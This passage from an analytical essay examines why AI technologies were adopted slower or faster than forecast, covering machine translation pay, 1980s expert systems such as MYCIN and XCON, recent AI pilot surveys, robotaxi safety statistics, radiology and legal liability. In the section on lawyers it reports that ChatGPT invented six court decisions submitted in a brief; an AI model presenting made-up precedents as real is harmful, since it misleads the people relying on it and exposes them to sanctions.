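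Whether correcting machine output helps translators depends on the rate they are paid for it and how much time it saves. If an agency pays 60 percent of the normal rate per word, the translator has to work 1.67 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Eleven of the twenty ALPAC volunteers who answered were willing to correct machine output regularly for less than their usual rate, and six of those would have taken half or less. Only one of the eleven corrected fast enough to earn as much per hour as they did by translating.

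Recent evidence on jobs seems to conflict. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that interpreter and translator employment will grow by about 2 percent from 2024 to 2034, slightly slower than the average for all occupations. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared almost 700 US local labor markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that the country had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than it would have had otherwise. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and literary translators, 36 percent of the translators who answered said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income.

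These findings can all be true. Employment can grow, but more slowly than it would have without the software. The official category also combines translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech in courts and hospitals, so growth in one group can hide losses in the other. The union's survey may overstate the losses, because members chose whether to answer and those who had lost work had more reason to. But the bureau's pay figures, with a median of $59,440 in May 2024, leave out the self-employed, and many translators are freelancers. When an agency cuts its freelance rates, neither the number of translators nor the official median wage changes.

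## Expert systems: fit with the job and the cost of upkeep

Dictation and translation programs spread slowly partly because they made so many mistakes. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers wrote MYCIN, an expert system to advise doctors on treating infections. Its advice was about as good as a specialist's, but doctors still never used it in routine care. In the early 1980s, market researchers expected expert systems to become a business worth billions of dollars.

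### How the rules work

To build an expert system, a programmer interviews a specialist and writes down what the specialist knows as "if-then" statements, or rules. A second program links the rules together. Here are three simplified rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, with invented numbers:

- If the patient had headaches for a week or more before coming to the hospital, there is some evidence (0.4) of tuberculosis.
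- If the patient has lived with someone who has tuberculosis, there is some evidence (0.5) of tuberculosis.
- If the total evidence of tuberculosis is above 0.6, prescribe drugs against it.

MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer. To decide on the drugs, it would need the total in the last rule, so it would look for rules with conclusions about tuberculosis, find the other two, and ask the doctor about headaches and household contacts. If the doctor answered yes to both, the second piece of evidence would remove half of the doubt left by the first, giving a total of 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. That is above 0.6, so the program would prescribe the drugs. A doctor who asked why could see the rules it had used.

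In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers wrote that they were somewhat surprised that such a simple method could perform at the level of an expert. But they also found that the rules recorded which facts go together without recording why. A chance pattern at one hospital, such as more *E. coli* infections among left-handed patients, looked the same as a definition that will always be true. Anyone who updated the rules later had to work out which ones might no longer be true.

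### What forecasters expected and what companies bought

International Resource Development, a market research firm, expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to grow from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion in ten years. It expected widespread medical use in about five years, and thought better diagnosis might eventually leave hospitals half empty. *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983), a post to an online discussion group, relays the summary of this forecast that the magazine *IEEE Computer* published in September 1983.

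*Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), from INPUT, another research firm, was a little more cautious. It forecast that spending on expert system applications would grow from $55 million in 1985 to $455 million in 1990. It listed obstacles, including software that cost up to $80,000 and a shortage of people trained to turn specialists' knowledge into rules, but under the heading "A.I. Market Exploding" it still forecast growth of about 50 percent a year for AI as a whole.

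The best early figures for actual sales come from *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), in a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which covers the market up to 1993.

| Who forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development | 1983 | $8 billion for all AI in 1993 | About $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
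| INPUT | 1985 | $455 million for expert system applications in 1990 | About $350 million for all expert systems in North America in 1993 |
| Cutter Information Corp. | 1989 | 7,000 mid-sized programs for building expert systems sold in 1989 | About 4,500 |
| Cutter Information Corp. | 1989 | 400 such programs for mainframe computers sold in 1989 | About 237 |

The definitions do not match exactly, particularly for hardware, but the ten-year forecast was about nine times too high. The market still grew quickly, almost thirteenfold in those ten years, or about 29 percent a year. To reach $8 billion, it would have had to grow 61 percent a year. A company that had planned for $8 billion would have gone bankrupt despite the growth, and many did fail. The Commerce Department found that four publicly held AI companies lost a combined $106 million on revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993.

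The newsletter's forecasts were too high even one year ahead. Its editor graded eleven predictions from the year before and marked eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. None of the eleven included a sales figure. The newsletter admitted in the same issue that sales in several categories had fallen short of its projections. The size of the market in past years was also uncertain, since a rival firm's estimates were about twice as high.

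Some people had predicted slower growth. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), a British research service for computing managers, predicted that expert systems would not revolutionize data processing within five years, because companies had only a handful of ordinary commercial projects and the benefits were hard to identify. Four years later it declared that it had been right (Butler Cox Foundation, 1987). Like the newsletter, it was grading its own forecast, but the sales figures support its conclusion.

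### Why doctors did not use MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received and sent all ten recommendations for each case to eight outside specialists, who did not know that one came from a computer. They judged 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student.

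MYCIN's 65 percent was 52 of 80 ratings, and the best specialist got 50. With only ten patients, that difference is not meaningful, so it is fair to say that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. More important for adoption, the test left out most of the work of using the program. An outside physician had chosen the cases from old records, and the researchers entered the data from a detailed summary of each one. On a ward, the doctor would have had to supply all of that information.

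Stanford had stopped developing the program by the time the results appeared in a medical journal. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the developers never ran the hospital trial they had planned, because they knew that doctors would probably reject the program for "mundane reasons". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long list of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, but the team did not have the resources to connect the machines. When the computer was busy, one consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

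Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although MYCIN's developers had evidence that they often chose badly. A forecaster who counted prescribing errors would have predicted a large market for MYCIN, even though asking doctors what they would pay for would have shown almost no demand.

Other reasons were that two of the team's infection specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on something new. Yu and colleagues noted that the legal questions were still open, presumably including who would be to blame for bad advice. The section on self-driving cars discusses that problem.

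The developers' next program, ONCOCIN, shows how much it mattered to fit a program into the surrounding work. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy. The team began by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic, where doctors already filled in a paper form for each patient. The team put the same form on a screen and added a 21-key pad for entering numbers. The program worked out its advice while the doctor typed, and it printed the notes for the patient's chart. Using the program took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork. Doctors needed half an hour of training, and the clinic began limited use in May 1981.

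Workflow fit is how well a tool suits the way people do a job, including the data, the software and who does what. ONCOCIN fitted much better than MYCIN, although it used similar reasoning. But fitting it to one clinic took a team of 29 people, and they could not simply copy the result to a hospital with different forms and computers. INPUT reported that expert systems across the industry needed "extensive customization" for each user. A forecaster who multiplied one success by the number of hospitals would have left out most of the cost.

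### XCON and its thousands of rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as collections of parts, and some customers ordered parts that would not work together or left out something essential. Technical editors checked each order and wrote instructions for assembling it. This was a bottleneck, and DEC had tried many times to automate it. In 1980 John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered an expert system, which DEC called XCON, that could do much of the work.

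XCON fitted the job from the start because it did a task that DEC already had to do, using orders that DEC already had. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year, and a textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

DEC found that XCON needed continuing maintenance. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the experience from inside the company. XCON arrived with about 750 rules, and DEC formed a group to correct and extend them. Nobody in the group knew the programming language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. When DEC adopted a related program to help its sales staff, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, so DEC had to train more people. It then set up a permanent course, with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance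 was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly twelve changes every working day. The program still did its job well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language. Wright (1993) calls upkeep the most serious drawback to appear after DEC began using the program.

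The yearly benefit of such a system is roughly

savings − (number of rules × share that change × cost of each change)

Suppose, for illustration, that each change cost $1,000 in staff time. DEC would have spent $3.1 million a year to save $25 million. A company with a tenth of DEC's orders but just as many kinds of parts would have spent the same $3.1 million to save only $2.5 million. The savings grow with the number of orders, while the upkeep depends on how much knowledge the system needs and how fast that knowledge changes. XCON was therefore good evidence only that expert systems could pay at a very large manufacturer.

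Medicine changes quickly too. Within five years of MYCIN's last update, doctors had begun using a new generation of antibiotics that changed the right treatment for several common infections. MYCIN had no rules for these drugs.

### How long the early systems lasted

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first wave of commercial systems by telephone, tracing an important subset of those listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992, about a third of this subset were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

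Companies abandoned the systems mostly for managerial reasons. Users did not accept the system, the people who had built it left, the company struggled to move from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities changed. Most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. MYCIN's developers give almost the same list of reasons. But Gill's respondents may have found it easier to blame a reorganization than their own software. A catalog of commercial applications probably also leaves out the projects that failed earliest, so the true survival rate could be lower. Companies often drop ordinary software too, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the loss was specific to expert systems.

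Losing two thirds of the systems in five years is the same as losing about 20 percent a year, and this limits how many can be in use at once. If a company builds 100 systems a year and drops 20 percent of its stock each year, the stock stops growing at about 500, because by then it loses as many as it builds:

systems in use, in the long run = systems built per year ÷ share dropped per year

Time reported in the late 1980s that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 expert systems and expected 2,000 by 1990. If Du Pont's systems had lasted no longer than the ones in Gill's study, it would have had to build about 400 a year to stay at 2,000. The textbook's figures for 1988 were lower than Time's, with 100 in use and 500 in development. Counting systems in development gives a much bigger number than counting systems in use, and the gap is wider when systems do not last.

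### Whether the hype was as bad as people remember

Muehlhauser read the original sources and found that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs, not the thinking machines that researchers are usually said to have promised and failed to deliver. Senior researchers warned against the excitement at the time. The phrase "AI winter", meaning a collapse in funding after disappointed hopes, comes from a panel discussion in 1984, when the boom was near its height. Fortune magazine published two skeptical articles, in 1982 and 1984. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate some early AI predictions, but his examples come from before 1973.

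This correction to the history is fair, and it makes the forecasters look worse. The market researchers forecast sales of the narrow programs that everyone agreed were feasible, and they were still wrong by a wide margin, even though they could have read the warnings.

A better defense is that the technology survived under other names. The newsletter predicted in 1990 that the term "expert systems" was about to disappear, and a former industry analyst writes in *AI memories* that people now call these programs rules engines. Banks and insurers still use such software to approve loans and check claims. The Commerce Department reported that 70 to 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree in the early 1990s, and that suppliers increasingly built it into other software, where buyers no longer recognized it as a separate product. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence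 past and future* cites a market researcher who put worldwide AI sales at $11.9 billion in 2002.

On that count, the $8 billion forecast came true up to nine years late. But the 2002 total included decision support systems and software agents, and almost any forecast comes true if the definition is broad enough. The figure for the largest companies doesn't measure how heavily they used expert systems, since a company with one program for diagnosing faulty pumps counted the same as DEC. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed organizations in Britain and found very little use, often for routine work. The forecasters correctly predicted that businesses would automate decisions with rules, but they were wrong about the date, the amount and who would earn the money.

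### AI pilots in 2025 and 2026

Companies now run pilots, or small trials, of AI tools, and many of these never reach regular use. The most quoted failure rate, 95 percent, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA, a group at MIT, published in 2025. Newspapers widely reported the figure as the share of AI pilots that fail.

The group reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. For AI tools built for a specific task, it found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated one, 20 percent had reached a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. The 5 percent amounts to only about three of the 52 organizations or eight of the 153 leaders. The test was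 also strict, because a tool that people used every day could fail it if nobody had noticed a clear gain. General-purpose chatbots did much better. About 80 percent of organizations had looked into them, and nearly 40 percent had deployed them.

A larger survey that year, by S&P Global Market Intelligence, found that the average organization dropped 46 percent of its AI trials before they reached production, and that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Some of that rise may only mean that companies were trying more things. I would guess that between a quarter and a half of serious pilots reached regular use in 2025, but the guess is rough because the studies define success so differently.

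Far fewer companies have changed how they work. *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. Of these, 81 percent said AI had made decisions and execution faster, but only 25 percent were using it to transform their business. Sixty percent had redesigned jobs around AI to some or a moderate extent, and 15 percent had done so substantially or completely. Deloitte sells advice on reorganizing companies, so it has a reason to find that they should reorganize more, but its clients also have a reason to overstate how much they have done.

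At some of these companies, employees work faster but still follow the same approval procedures. Suppose a contract takes 4 hours to draft and 36 hours to review and sign. If AI cuts drafting by 75 percent, to 1 hour, the contract is ready after 37 hours instead of 40, only 7.5 percent sooner. Approval procedures are also slow to change because someone has to be responsible for the result, and at 23 percent of the organizations it was unclear who was responsible when an AI system caused harm.

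The largest difference from the 1980s is that nobody has to write the rules by hand. A language model learns from text, so a company can try one without first interviewing its specialists for months, and it does not have to correct 3,100 rules a year. When medical knowledge changes, the developer can train a new model, or the hospital can give the model the latest guidelines. That removes most of the work that made XCON so hard to maintain.

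MYCIN's other problem remains. The model needs the company's records, which, like Stanford's laboratory results, often sit in several systems that do not share data. Someone also has to decide what an AI agent may read and change. MYCIN could only give advice, but in the Deloitte survey 40 percent of organizations let AI act without human approval to some or a moderate extent, so permissions matter more. Upkeep has also changed. DEC decided when to change a rule in XCON, but a company that rents a model depends on a supplier who replaces it every few months. Each time, the company has to check that its instructions still produce the results it wants, because a newer model may handle a particular task differently even though it is usually better on average.

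These costs could fall quickly, because agents can now write much of the code that connects systems, or use the same screens as an employee. I think this is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the record of expert systems. In the 1980s, fitting a program to a job took specialists, who were scarce and became scarcer as demand grew.

Employees can also now use AI without waiting for their employers to buy it. Project NANDA found that about 40 percent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. MYCIN ran on one research computer at Stanford, so doctors could not have used it that way. A forecast based on company pilots would therefore have underestimated the share of workers using AI. Basing a forecast of how many companies had changed how they operate on those workers would have given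 too high a figure.

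## Self-driving cars: rare errors with severe costs

MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, so nobody had to decide who would be responsible for its bad advice. A company has to settle that question before its first driverless trip. Its cars also have to beat a high standard, because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death, so a car can perform perfectly in demonstrations for reporters and investors and still be far more dangerous than the drivers it would replace.

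### Forecasts from 2012 to 2020

Forecasters used "self-driving" for three different products. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and stays responsible. A driverless service, which engineers call Level 4, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in a limited area and in suitable weather. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person can. According to roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), no company claimed to have one at the start of 2026.

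| Who and when | Claim | What was true at the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 Google's project, by then called Waymo, drove selected families around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several models with commercially viable autonomous driving by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance |
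| BI Intelligence, a market research service, 2015 | 10 million cars with self-driving features on the road by 2020 | Probably right for driver assistance, which the definition included, but hopelessly wrong for driverless cars |
| Ford, 2016 | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | No such car. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed the company that was building the system |
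| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers provided nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The trip did not happen |
| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise postponed it, and first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
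| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had several hundred cars in 2022 |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |

Most of these forecasts said that a product would go on sale. Zimmer's forecast was about adoption, measured as a share of rides, and the actual share was close to zero. The BI Intelligence forecast was roughly right or wrong by a factor of thousands, depending on which of two products it is taken to describe. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis also mixed the two products. Tesla had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road with the cameras and computer that Musk considered sufficient, but their software was driver assistance.

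Brooks keeps a separate list of twenty forecasts, collected in 2017 from major executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judges that none of them came true, even late. Nobody knows how many cautious executives the list leaves out. But the companies on it spent billions of dollars acting on their forecasts, which suggests they took them seriously.

### Why the last situations take longest

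Suppose a car runs into trouble that it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles on average. The chance that it drives a given distance without trouble is

e^(−distance ÷ average miles between troubles)

The drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles, so this car would finish it without a problem about three times in four. Musk's demonstration, had it succeeded, would have been weak evidence of reliability. Data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, imply that human drivers on ordinary city streets are in a police-recorded crash about once every 246,000 miles. Not every problem would cause a crash, but a car that seems nearly finished to its passengers may still need to become many times more reliable.

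Improvement also slows. Engineers fix the common problems first, because their test cars encounter them every day. A fleet that drives a million miles has only about a one-in-ten chance of encountering a situation that comes up once in ten million miles, and engineers usually need to see a problem several times to understand it. Simulation helps with situations that somebody has thought of, but for the rest, each tenfold gain in safety takes roughly ten times as much driving.

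Most of Waymo's recent troubles are of this kind. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. A month earlier, Brooks saw a smaller example outside his house. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep, narrow street, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

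### How many miles prove that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They started with the easiest case, in which the cars kill no one during the test.

1. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. For human drivers in 2013 it was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109.
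2. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n. When F is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−F × n).
3. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers could still go a long way without a death by luck. For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be long enough that this luck would happen only 5 percent of the time, so e^(−F × n) = 0.05.
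4. Solving for n gives n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, n is 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive the miles needed to compare death rates. The same method requires less than 4 million miles for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. So a company can show fairly soon that its cars injure fewer people, but needs much longer to show that they kill fewer.

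Real fleets will have some deaths, which increases the number of test miles needed. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles when the difference is large. A fleet that was only 20 percent safer would need about 5 billion miles to show it.

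*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that the calculation also treats the system and the way people use it as fixed. But Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new cities. Strictly, the miles an old version drove in Phoenix are little evidence of how safely a new version drives in Denver. In practice, most engineers would accept them as partial evidence, and how much weight to give them is a matter of judgment.

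Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not test-drive their cars enough to prove them safe before selling them. Companies can collect enough miles only by carrying passengers, but they need those miles to justify carrying passengers in the first place. Regulators and companies had to find a way to begin without proof, and no forecast in the table above included time for that.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

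Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data, and must have passed RAND's 275 million within days. But RAND's figure applies only if nobody has died, and two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car killed a person in San Francisco when it ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after hitting the back of a Waymo.

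A rough test is still possible. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the same kinds of streets in the areas where Waymo then operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes. With six expected, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. This just misses the usual 5 percent standard and is consistent with Waymo's statement that it does not yet have enough miles to test for deaths separately.

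For less severe crashes the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes earlier peer-reviewed papers that used similar methods on 7.1 million miles and then on 56.7 million. Waymo's researchers led those papers, so the Institute's study is a useful check. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of every driverless crash and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

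The size of the advantage depends a good deal on the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. These adjustments are sensible, but they explain why Waymo finds a 90 percent reduction in injuries there and the Institute's data show about 76 percent. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the Institute found only a 35 percent reduction. In Austin it found a rate 3 percent higher than the human one, though from very few crashes.

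Both comparisons also leave out freeways, and their human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating the average is easier than beating a careful driver. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. These limits are unlikely to reverse the result, but the findings cover only Waymo, and only the places where it has driven.

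Waymo provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected that at this rate it would probably reach a million a week by early 2026. By September 2026 it was providing about 4 million trips a month, or a little over 900,000 a week, according to Bloomberg estimates reported in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Rides doubled about every five months up to April 2025 and about every eight or nine months after that. Growth was still fast, but extending the early trend gave a forecast that was too high.

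Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with Waymo service. Waymo's cars now drive about 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 16,000 of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles driven by all American vehicles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from regulators' data that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second.

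Other services are smaller or less complete. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks reports that the service began with 30 cars, that Musk promised 500 in Austin by the end of the year, and that the target had shrunk to about 60 by November. Tesla began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026, more than five years after the date Musk had given for a million such cars.

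In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Such recalls are usually software updates, but *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final fix for the lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways. Waymo had already stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a similar earlier recall.

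### Late, smaller and growing

Driverless taxis arrived three to five years later than the 2016 and 2017 forecasts predicted, if a small paid service in one or two cities counts as meeting them. The forecasts of large numbers have still not come true. Waymo's 2018 plan implied a million trips a day, and in September 2026 the company was providing about 130,000. Zimmer's forecast has not come close. Use is growing, but nobody can yet tell whether driverless taxis will become a normal way to travel or a service for big, warm cities, because it is hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part.

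Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated the sceptics as vindicated after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise's cars, but Waymo stayed in business and within three years of the column was providing millions of rides a month.

Brooks, the sceptic featured in the column, has kept a better record than most. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has marked them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than". He predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he did not mark himself wrong, because remote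 workers sometimes help the cars.

A commenter on *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, calvinfo's post of Brooks's latest scorecard, accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" for this. The commenter said that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024 and Zoox 28,000, and argued that cars which need so little help are driving themselves.

Both sides used poor numbers. Companies report disengagements from tests with a person at the wheel, and these leave out most remote help. Brooks wrote that people believe the cars need remote help every few miles. California's data for the third quarter of 2026 measure this help directly. Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops, or about one every 200 miles. A passenger on a four-mile ride would seldom notice, but the help matters a great deal for Waymo's costs because the company has to pay people to stand by.

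The commenter is right about what passengers can buy, and Brooks's forecast was too pessimistic. But Brooks has a point about whether the promised technology exists, since executives in 2017 promised cars that needed no one. His verdict on the twenty executives also depends on whether a car with remote helpers counts as driverless. If it does, a few of their forecasts came true late; otherwise, none has.

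Another problem with Brooks's scoring is that a "no earlier than" forecast can't be wrong until the event happens, so someone who answered "never" to everything would have had a nearly perfect score for years. Such forecasts guard well against hype but don't help an investor judge when to expect anything. Brooks does acknowledge that some of his forecasts were too optimistic. He expected electric cars to reach 30 percent of American sales no earlier than 2027, which people called pessimistic at the time, but their share was under 8.5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025.

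### What an error costs and who pays

Error cost covers the harm done by a mistake that nobody catches and who has to answer for it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programs. Cruise had also made matters worse by being slow to tell regulators about the dragging. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

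The compensation itself is affordable. If each death cost a company $10 million and its cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, it would pay about 11 cents a mile. A typical Waymo ride in California takes about eight miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, so that is about 90 cents a ride. But if each death also ended a $10 billion program, the expected cost would be about $109 a mile, which no taxi service could afford.

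A driverless fleet runs the same software in every car, so a regulator who loses trust in one car has reason to stop them all, whereas other drivers keep their licenses when a human driver kills someone. This is why the first driverless companies had to be much safer than human drivers before they could grow, and why one of them could fail after a single crash.

The consequences also depend on what the car did. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. The pedestrian died. The crash began much like the one that ruined Cruise, but the Waymo had slowed, and the company published the details promptly and kept operating.

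### Radiology

When Hinton urged people in November 2016 to stop training radiologists, he said AI might need ten years to outperform them instead of five. That ten-year period ended in November 2026. Keenable's curated list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* records that radiologists were still in short supply and using AI as an aid. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

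The capability part of the forecast has held up well. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. These products flag scans that may show a stroke so that a doctor looks at those first, mark suspicious spots on mammograms and measure tumors. Nearly all leave the final report to a radiologist.

The best test of this arrangement is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal. In the other, software scored the risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Radiologists in the software group still looked at every scan, but they had 44 percent less reading to do and found 29 percent more cancers.

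Mousa reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48 percent higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed one of the best-paid jobs in medicine during a shortage of radiologists.

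Responsibility for errors explains part of this. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for a missed cancer, but if a hospital let software sign, the hospital would be responsible. Mousa found that some malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and that one policy has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital with this kind of insurance that let software read scans alone would save radiologists' time but take on an uninsured risk.

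But responsibility is probably not the whole explanation. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. If AI halved the reading time, each radiologist could handle about 22 percent more work. If demand for scans grew by 5 percent a year, it would use up that gain in four years. The evidence does not show how much of the shortage comes from liability rather than demand. The split matters to a forecaster because insurers could change their rules within a year or two, while an aging population will go on needing scans.

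### A lawyer's signature

Lawyers have adopted AI much faster than hospitals have handed diagnosis over to it, even though legal errors also have consequences. Brooks mentions lawyers and judges who relied on precedents that a language model had made up. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that its legal claims have a basis, even if AI wrote the draft.

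Lawyers could still use AI under the rule. A careful lawyer can catch this kind of error by looking up every case before filing, which takes some extra work. The legal profession therefore let software write first drafts, but it kept lawyers responsible for them and did not let software file cases on its own. A missed tumor is harder to catch, because another doctor would have to read the scan, which is the work the software was supposed to save. In a car, the error and the harm may be only a second apart, which leaves little time to catch the error.

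### When the barrier gets lower

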